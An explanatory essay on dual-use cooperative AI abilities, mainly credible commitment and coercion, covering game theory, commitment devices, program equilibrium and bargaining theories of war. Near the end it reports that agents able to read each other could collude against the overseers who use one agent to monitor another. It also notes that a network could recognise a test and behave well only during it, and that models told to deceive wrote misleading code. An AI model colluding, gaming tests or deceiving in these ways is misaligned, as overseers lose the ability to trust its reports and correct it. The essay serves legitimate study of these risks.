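# Dual-Use Cooperative Abilities in AI: Credible Commitment, Coercion and Differential Progress

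## Background: cooperation problems and abilities with two uses

Dual-use cooperative abilities are skills or tools that help agents reach outcomes good for all of them but also help one agent coerce another. The clearest example is credible commitment. An agent commits to a course of action by making it impossible to back out, or by ensuring that it would be worse off if it did. A commitment is credible when the others involved believe the agent will carry it out.

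Suppose an AI system negotiates for one side in a border war and can bind that side's forces to a commitment in a way the enemy can verify. It could commit them to hold fire as long as the enemy does. An enemy that had kept fighting mainly for fear of a surprise attack could then stop safely. But the system could also commit the same forces to shell a city next week unless the enemy pays. The enemy would have as much reason to believe this threat as the ceasefire offer, because the same mechanism binds the forces in both cases.

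### Payoffs, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses "cooperation problem" for a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Game theorists describe such a situation by listing the players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of moves. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. It need not measure money or selfish advantage, so an AI agent that faithfully represents a charity also has payoffs.

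The best-known cooperation problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the border war, "cooperate" means holding fire and "defect" means attacking. Each side gets 3 if both hold fire and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

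If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column by the same reasoning, so both defect and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whatever the exact numbers, as long as a player likes defecting alone best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone least. Some writers also require that the players could not do better by taking turns defecting. These numbers meet that condition because taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

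Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But neither side can make this change alone, because a side that stops shooting on its own reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.

A Pareto improvement need not be fair, and whether a change counts as one depends on the starting point. If Row is already getting 5 and Column 0, a move to mutual cooperation is not a Pareto improvement, because Row would lose by it. When a victim of extortion pays, both parties may well be better off than if the threatener had carried out the threat, which would make the payment a Pareto improvement on the attack. But compared with a world in which nobody made a threat, the victim has lost money. The fact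 that both sides prefer a deal to the alternative therefore does not show that they have cooperated.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection, the game's equilibrium. The story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. The same structure also appears outside crime and war. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each would most like to have both caps, so each does better by keeping their own whatever the other does, and the swap that both want doesn't happen. Any market has to overcome this problem, and Dafoe and colleagues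 mention credit cards, government-backed currency and consumer protection rules as some of the ways societies have done so.

More talk would not help here, because both players already know everything about the game and each would still have a reason to defect. The right kind of commitment can help. If Row binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, Column defects and gets 5. If Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. This is a conditional commitment, meaning one whose content depends on what others do or commit to. The demand for money in the border war has the same conditional form.

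### Chicken

In the game of Chicken two drivers head straight for each other. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, and each would rather swerve than crash. Doubling the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, which removes the fractions and leaves the game otherwise unchanged, gives this table:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
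| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver should go straight if the other is going to swerve, and swerve if the other is going to go straight. So there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Announcing "I am going straight" does little to settle which equilibrium they reach, because the other driver can pretend not to have heard it or not to believe it.

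In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random and swerves half the time. If Column does this, Row gets 1.5 on average from swerving (half of 2 plus half of 1) and 1.5 from going straight (half of 3 plus half of 0), so Row has no reason to change. The same holds for Column. The drivers then crash one time in four.

Suppose Row can bind itself to go straight, and Column can see this. Column gets 1 if it swerves and 0 if it doesn't, so it swerves. Dafoe and colleagues present this as a case in which commitment averts disaster. Compared with the coin-tossing equilibrium, Row's commitment removes the risk of a crash and raises the combined payoff from 3 to 4. But it also lowers Column's payoff from 1.5 to 1, while doubling Row's to 3. We cannot call this use of commitment cooperative or coercive without first deciding what would have happened otherwise. Column might also commit, and if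 both drivers bind themselves to go straight, they crash.

### Interests that partly conflict

Both of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests agree on some points and clash on others. Dafoe and colleagues place such games between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps all of them, and games of pure conflict, such as chess. Promises and threats are of much use only in mixed-motive games. Players who want exactly the same thing have no reason to threaten one another. When their interests are completely opposed, they have nothing to offer one another, and a player who can hurt its opponent will do so without making demands first, because the harm is already a gain.

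Mixed motives are also the normal case. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 games with two players and two moves each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. AI research long leaned towards games of pure conflict, and its famous successes came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues found that when machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent work, about 10 to 15% of those citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They wanted the field to turn towards games that leave room for cooperation, but those games also leave room for coercion.

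### Coercion, dual use and differential progress

Coercion is getting something from another party through threats or force. A threat is a commitment to harm another party if it does not do as asked, and a promise is a commitment to reward it, or to refrain from harming it, if it does. Coercion is not wrong by definition. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a parent who physically stops a child from running into the road, and most people accept that a state may punish thieves. Still, few people would want everyone to become better at coercion. Cooperation benefits those who take part, whereas coercion may only move wealth from one party to another while exposing people to harm.

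Something is dual-use if people can use it for benefit and for harm. The term comes from Cold War export controls, where it referred to goods with both civilian and military uses, and its meaning has since broadened. Differential progress means advancing beneficial or protective abilities faster than harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course on the subject, illustrates this with fast cars and seat belts, since the number of road deaths depends partly on which arrives first. People disagree about whether the idea can be applied to cooperative abilities, because the beneficial and harmful ones are so entangled.

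### Where the question arose

The worry about commitment appears in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019–20 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center works to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and it came to the topic through its concern about threats. It thinks strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Much of the agenda proposes research into how AI systems could make credible commitments and so avoid destructive conflict, but it also raises the possibility that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more common.

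The agenda also observes that human societies help people make some kinds of commitments but not others. Courts will enforce a contract, but blackmailers generally cannot ask a court to imprison them if they fail to carry out their threats. The agenda asks how much would change if agents could make any kind of credible commitment, and leaves the question open.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December 2020 as a founding statement for a new research field. Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI researchers should work directly on the abilities that cooperation needs, and they listed coercive capabilities among the field's potential downsides. Commitment is, on their account, only one of several abilities that can serve both cooperation and harm. Knowing what another agent wants helps an agent find a deal that suits it, but also helps it find the other's weak points. An agent that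 has learned to make others believe its honest messages has learned much of what it needs to deceive them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures, brought these two lines of work together. Its trustees include Allan Dafoe, the first author of *Open Problems*, and Jesse Clifton, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that it should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They added that nobody could tell whether this was working without a way to define and measure cooperative intelligence, and their own work on that was at an early stage. The foundation now includes differential progress in its mission statement and counts commitment to coercive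 threats among the dangers it is concerned with. In its course material, however, it concedes that what differential progress would look like in this field "does not yet have a clear answer", and one of its grant areas invites work on how far such progress is possible at all.

### Agents that act for different principals

For some years the question was largely theoretical, because few AI agents had anyone to bargain with. Agents that worked together usually had the same principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for), and so had little reason to threaten each other. Agents have now begun to bargain for different principals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a classified marketplace that ran for a week among employees in the company's San Francisco office. *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December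 2026) reports on research at Yale that pits five leading models against one another to find out which comes out ahead when two agents bargain.

Anthropic also wanted to know whether stronger models would have an advantage in negotiations. An agent can get a better result for its principal by finding a deal that gives both sides more or by pressuring the other side harder. A principal that cares only about its own result has reason to want both skills.

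In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for research worth up to $10 million, with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. The announcement forecasts that millions of agents built by different organisations will soon be negotiating and transacting with one another. The full text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, says that most groups of agents still answer to a single principal, and that groups whose agents answer to different principals are only beginning to appear.

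The terms of the call reflect the dual-use concern. They exclude work that mainly aims to make agents more capable, including work on general cooperative capability, unless it has a clear safety motivation. But Schmidt Sciences and its partners do want research on methods by which agents can commit credibly without a third party to enforce the result, for instance by handing a task to a sub-agent whose code the other side can check. In the same paragraph, they ask for defences against threats.

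## What makes a commitment credible, and how software can make one

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment and credibility separately. An actor is committed when backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off than following through. Credibility depends on whether others believe the actor will follow through, so either can exist without the other. A general who secretly mines the army's only road of retreat is committed, but not credibly, because the enemy doesn't know about the mines. A successful bluffer is credible without being committed.

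Intentions, predictions and announcements can resemble commitments, but they are not binding. A government that sincerely intends to hold fire can change its mind tomorrow without penalty. An analyst who expects the government to hold fire because it has run out of shells is making a prediction, which may be correct, but the government is free to attack as soon as new shells arrive. A mere announcement that the government will hold fire is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send and binds nobody.

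Cheap talk is still useful where interests agree. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They would be unlikely to do so without talking, but a non-binding conversation can settle which contract to sign, and the signed contract then binds them.

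A penalty makes a promise credible if it exceeds what the actor would gain by breaking the promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the border war, a side that expects the other to hold fire can get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding fire, so it gains 2 by attacking. Suppose it has left a deposit with a neutral bank and loses the deposit if it attacks. If the deposit is worth 1, attacking is still the better choice, but if it is worth more than 2, holding fire is better. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "soft" commitment because it changes the actor's incentives. A "hard" commitment removes an option altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats and can no longer retreat.

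### Why giving up options can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having fewer options can be a strength in bargaining, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then had many chances to see it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

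A house is worth $200,000 to its owner and $300,000 to the only buyer, and both know this. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But at any such price, at least one of them would have accepted a slightly worse one, and the other knows it, so these facts don't determine the price they agree on. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a friend and shows the owner the papers. If the buyer pays more than $210,000 for the house, the friend receives $100,000. At a price of $211,000, the buyer would gain $89,000 on the house and lose $100,000 on the bet, so the buyer will refuse. The owner gains $10,000 by selling at $210,000 and nothing by holding out, and therefore sells.

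The buyer got this price only by making some of their own options worse. The trick would fail if the penalty were $20,000, because the buyer could pay $250,000 and still come out $30,000 ahead. It would also fail if the owner never saw the papers, or suspected that the friend would secretly waive the penalty.

### Types of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if an agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several parties consent. It is also either unconditional, meaning the agent will do the same thing whatever happens, or conditional, meaning what the agent does depends on other agents or events.

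| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm builds its factories around one technical standard | A shop advertises that it will match any competitor's price |
| **Multilateral** | Two states sign a treaty to scrap their missiles by a set date | A buyer and a seller sign a contract under which payment falls due on delivery |

Unilateral unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, since any action that is hard to reverse can serve as one. Unilateral conditional ones are much harder, because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral.

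In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to hold fire invites an attack, whereas a promise to hold fire only if the other side does gives that side a reason to cooperate. Letting both sides make the unconditional promise does not help. If one side expects the other to promise, it gets 3 by promising too and 5 by not promising and attacking. If it expects the other not to promise, it gets 0 by promising and 1 by not promising. Each side therefore does better by not promising, so the choice of whether to promise is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. A conditional promise avoids this problem because the side that makes it never holds fire alone.

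Conditional commitments can be circular. If both sides commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual ceasefire and mutual attack are both consistent with their commitments. If one side commits to matching the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would then have to be $50 lower than the other. Their remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other party's choice of commitment rather than on the resulting action. A newspaper could apply this rule by refusing any advertisement that doesn't set a definite price for every advertisement a rival might place.

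The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States avoids circularity in this way. Electors from the states choose the president, and most states give all their electors to the winner of the state's own vote. A state joins the compact by passing a law that gives its electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough states have joined to decide the election. Each law is a unilateral conditional commitment, and its condition depends on the other states' laws, not on how their electors eventually vote. Once enough states have joined, all the conditions are met at the same moment, and the separate laws have the same effect as one unconditional agreement among those states.

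### What does the binding

A commitment device makes breaking a deal either impossible or harmful to whoever breaks it. Reputation can do this, because a party that breaks one deal risks losing future ones. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is an even chance of another, and that each side permanently stops cooperating with a partner that has defected. On average there will be one further round. Keeping the deal is worth 3 now and 3 later, and breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 later, so both total 6. If another round is more likely than that, keeping the deal is worth more. Reputation fails when the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the future loss, or when nobody notices the breach. It also fails when the defector can return under a new name, which is a particular problem with AI agents because their owners can easily create and delete them. Hammond and colleagues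 suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that its record follows it.

An actor can also delegate the decision to someone whose behaviour the other side can foresee. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, each spouse in a divorce can hire one of two types of lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but fight tough ones. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer only makes the other spouse's lawyer fight too. This depends on each spouse knowing which type the other has hired. If a client can secretly change lawyers or instructions, the delegation may have no effect, though economists disagree about how far this is true. The delegate may also abuse the power, like an auctioneer who learns what bidders are willing to pay and uses that against them.

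A contract binds each party because it expects a court to make it pay if it breaks the agreement. But lawsuits are expensive, and the parties cannot foresee every situation the contract should cover. Courts also have little power over some parties, such as foreign governments or anonymous agents.

Trusted hardware can provide a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is inside. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the code it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. Schlegel and Sun (2025) report in *Conditional Recall* that this protection slows computation by no more than 7% on one generation of Nvidia's AI chips, which makes it practical for language models. But attackers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing how long operations take or which parts of memory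 the processor uses. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. It can hold a deposit and pay it out when set conditions are met, and neither party can stop it. People already entrust large sums to smart contracts, which makes them one of the few commitment devices for software that have faced determined attackers. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues) puts the incentives at stake at between several million and billions of dollars. It identifies weaknesses in privacy, integrity and the conduct of intermediaries. For example, those who decide the order in which transactions enter the ledger can profit by putting their own first. Smart contracts also control only what is on the ledger, so they cannot stop an attack that happens off it,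 though they can confiscate the attacker's deposit afterwards.

An AI agent can serve as a commitment device if its owner gives it instructions that others can audit and that the owner cannot later change. Hammond and colleagues point out that such an agent could act on more complex conditions than people could write into an ordinary contract. But the agent might misjudge whether those conditions hold. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. This risk is hard to remove because a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so the owner has a reason to exclude anyone who might catch a mistake.

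### Agents that can forget

Software may also be able to commit to forgetting, which people cannot reliably do. This matters because a buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after having seen it. Schlegel and Sun illustrate this paradox, identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with an American agent in Moscow who wants to defect and sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB will not pay before checking the names, but after checking them it could keep the information without paying.

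The deal could go ahead if the KGB had an inspector who was certain to forget the names whenever no sale followed. An AI agent in trusted hardware could do this job. The seller uses remote attestation to check which program is running, then gives the agent the list. The agent examines the list and reports only whether to buy. If the parties do not agree on a price, the hardware erases everything the agent has read. This binds the buyer by removing the information it would need to cheat.

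The commitment fails if someone has kept a hidden copy or if the hardware leaks. The buyer may also learn something about the list from the agent's report, even if the report is only a refusal to buy. Verifiable forgetting can also harm others. A monopolist is often tempted to cut its price after selling to its keenest customers, so customers who expect this will wait, which keeps the first price down. Schlegel and Sun argue that a seller able to credibly forget its past customers could extract more from them.

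### Programs that read each other

The devices so far mostly depend on something outside the agreement, such as a court or a chip, to enforce it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that two programs can support cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma just by reading each other. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

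Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the text of the other before it chooses a move. Both players could submit the same program, one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts then match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player instead submits a program with any other text, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium.

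*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same rule in the 1980s. Later writers call the program CliqueBot. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too.

Exact matching is too strict to be very useful in practice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to know in advance which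 ones deserve cooperation.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. If that probability is one in ten, two such programs start a chain of simulations that is ten programs long on average. Eventually one simulated program cooperates without running another simulation, and each program above it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation one time in ten and averages a payoff of 1.4, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

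With three players this no longer works, because each program has to simulate two others, each of which has to simulate two more, so the simulations multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) fixes this by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the process always ends. The paper also proves that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot support every outcome that exact matching can.

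Barasz and colleagues instead designed a program, FairBot, that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each one's choice depends on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for writing proofs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

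Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The formal system can derive this from the programs' code, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. They can do so even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

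These proofs assume that the programs can search for as long as they need. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The paper also puts the theory into a form that a computer can check.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and offer PrudentBot as an improvement. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator, which gets 0 while PrudentBot gets 5. Being able to prove what another program will do protects PrudentBot from exploitation and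 helps it find programs to exploit.

### Good and bad outcomes that commitments can support

Tennenholtz's method extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players can submit programs that follow an agreed plan if everyone has submitted the same program, and that otherwise punish whoever deviated. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in two-player games with a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can sustain any outcome the game allows, or any random mixture of outcomes, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This holds even though either player may decline to commit and play the original game. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

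Random mixtures matter because some games have no single outcome that treats both players well. In one of the paper's examples, each player can fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. The best fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who gives way, which gives each player an average of 5. Programs that randomise separately can give each player an average of at most 3.125, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. To toss a coin that neither can rig, each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. If one player picks its number evenly at random, the result is evenly random whatever the other picks.

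The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the power to commit does not determine which outcome the players reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side can always secure 1 by attacking. The players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3, or mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. They can also sustain a plan in which Column always holds fire while Row attacks two times out of three and holds fire the rest of the time. Row then averages about 4.33 and Column averages 1. Column has no reason to leave this arrangement, because Row's device would respond by attacking every time and Column would still get no more than 1.

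The minimum in the theorem gives weak protection, because it is what a player can secure when the other does its worst. If the opponent can do great harm, this minimum may be very low, and the opponent can exploit that by making threats. Outsiders have no protection at all. When every shop in a market promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop can win customers by cutting its own price, and Kalai and colleagues note that such promises can sustain the price a monopolist would charge. Customers then pay more, even though the promises seem to favour them.

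The result also assumes that the players know everything about the game. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to players with private information, who can condition what they reveal on the others' commitments and on what the others agree to reveal.

### What AI agents can use now

AI agents already have access to some of these devices. They can operate smart contracts, their owners can run them in trusted hardware, and their principals can sign contracts on their behalf. Programs that read each other remain more theoretical. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications.

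Language models can often tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed strategy names that hinted at their behavior, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. That is impressive for a 2025 model, but a party staking something valuable on another's code would want a much lower error rate.

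The researchers then had models write programs to play against each other. After each round, each model saw its opponent's last program and revised its own. Models told to deceive wrote some programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. These models did not do much better than their opponents, but being able to read a program does not ensure that the reader will understand its purpose. The researchers also estimated which types of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

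In these experiments the models committed themselves through short programs that anyone could read. The neural network that writes such a program is harder to check. Remote attestation can establish which network is running and what instructions it has received, but not what it will do with them. Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which would rule out FairBot's approach.

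Agents may still be able to cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. Often one agent can question another but not inspect its workings, or knows only that the same company made both. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. They see this as a concern because some safety methods rely on one AI agent to report another's misconduct, and cooperation between those agents would mean collusion against the people overseeing them. They therefore suggest that designers may need to control how much agents can learn about one another.

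Observers can test a model when they cannot prove what it will do. If it keeps its word in all of 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it would break its word less than about three times in 1,000 under the same conditions. But the real situation may differ from the trials, particularly if much more is at stake. The method of Cooper and colleagues works because a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network, which could recognise a test, keep its word during it and break it later.

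A more promising approach is to have the model write a short program, give that program control of a deposit, and let the other side inspect the program instead of the network. This can guarantee what happens to the deposit. But if the model can also give orders to an army, the program cannot stop it from ordering an attack. The deposit will deter an attack only if it is worth more than the attack would gain.

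## How commitment helps rivals avoid conflict

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree on the eventual division of the spoils without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rivals so often fail to do so. Many standard explanations don't answer this question. For example, a government may expect to gain from a war, and there may be no world police force to stop it, but neither fact explains why it didn't use its strength to negotiate a better deal and avoid the losses of fighting.

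Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is worth 60 to A (70 minus 10) and 20 to B (30 minus 10). War gives them 80 in total, while a peaceful split gives them the full 100. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is at least as good as war for both sides.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Making A stronger moves the range up but does not eliminate it, so an imbalance of power is not in itself a reason to fight. The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon finds the second assumption plausible because a leader who preferred a 50% chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half would resemble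 a compulsive gambler.

So to explain why rational sides go to war, we have to identify what stops them from finding a split in this range or keeping to one.

### When the balance of power is about to shift

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 this year and another 100 next year, and a war this year settles who gets both. A's chance of winning is 0.7 this year but will drop to 0.3 next year, because B is building up its army. Each year B proposes a split, and A either accepts it or fights. Both sides know all of this.

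If A attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus the cost of 10, which is 130. B can expect 50. If A waits, a war next year will be worth only 20 to it (30 minus 10), so B will offer 20 then and A will accept. This year, B can offer at most the whole 100. Peace therefore gives A at most 120, which is less than 130, so A attacks.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 130 | 50 |
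| Peace on the best terms B can offer without a binding promise | 120 | 80 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 40 next year | 140 | 60 |

B would pay more to avoid the war. If it gave A everything this year and 40 next year, each side would be 10 better off than after a war. But next year B could break its promise, offer 20 and keep the other 20 for itself, and A knows this. A commitment device would solve the problem, such as a deposit of more than 20 that B leaves with a neutral bank and loses if it offers less than it promised.

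In Fearon's account, A, the declining side, fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side has misjudged the other and A does not fear that B will attack. He sees something of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but it would have had no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this caused the war by itself, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

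A smaller shift in power would not lead to war. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, B would have to offer 40 next year to avoid a fight, and A could get up to 140 by waiting. Who makes the offers also matters. If A made them next year, it could ask for 40 even with a 0.3 chance of winning, because B would get only 60 by fighting. But if A's chance fell to 0.1, B could get 80 by fighting, so A could get at most 20 next year however the two sides bargained, and would attack now. In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what is left to share after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*).

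B could also reassure A by binding itself not to enlarge its army, or by handing over some of the resources behind its growth. European powers once expected a state that had gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack. He also points out that A, the declining side, could solve the problem itself. Suppose A commits to a threat to fight next year unless it receives 35. B would keep 65 by agreeing and get 60 by fighting, so it agrees. A's total is then 135, more than the 130 it would get by attacking now, so the threat prevents a war.

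A similar problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters do not help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. In the single-prize example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. A surprise attack is worth 75 to A, or 35 to B. No split of 100 gives both sides that much, so at least one of them always has a reason to strike. Both would still prefer a split of 70 and 30 to open war, and they could have it if each could credibly commit not to attack.

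Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

### Hidden information and prizes that cannot be shared

Rivals may also fail to reach a deal because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning the prize is 0.7 or 0.3, while B thinks the two equally likely. A will accept no less than 60 if it is strong and no less than 20 if it is weak. If B offers 60, A always accepts and B keeps 40. If B offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with 20 on average. The low offer therefore gives B an average of 50, so B does better with it even though it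 leads to war half the time.

If A is strong, it could tell B so, but a weak A would say the same thing to get 60 instead of 20, so B has no reason to believe the claim. Proof would convince B, but giving it can be dangerous. Fearon recounts that before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

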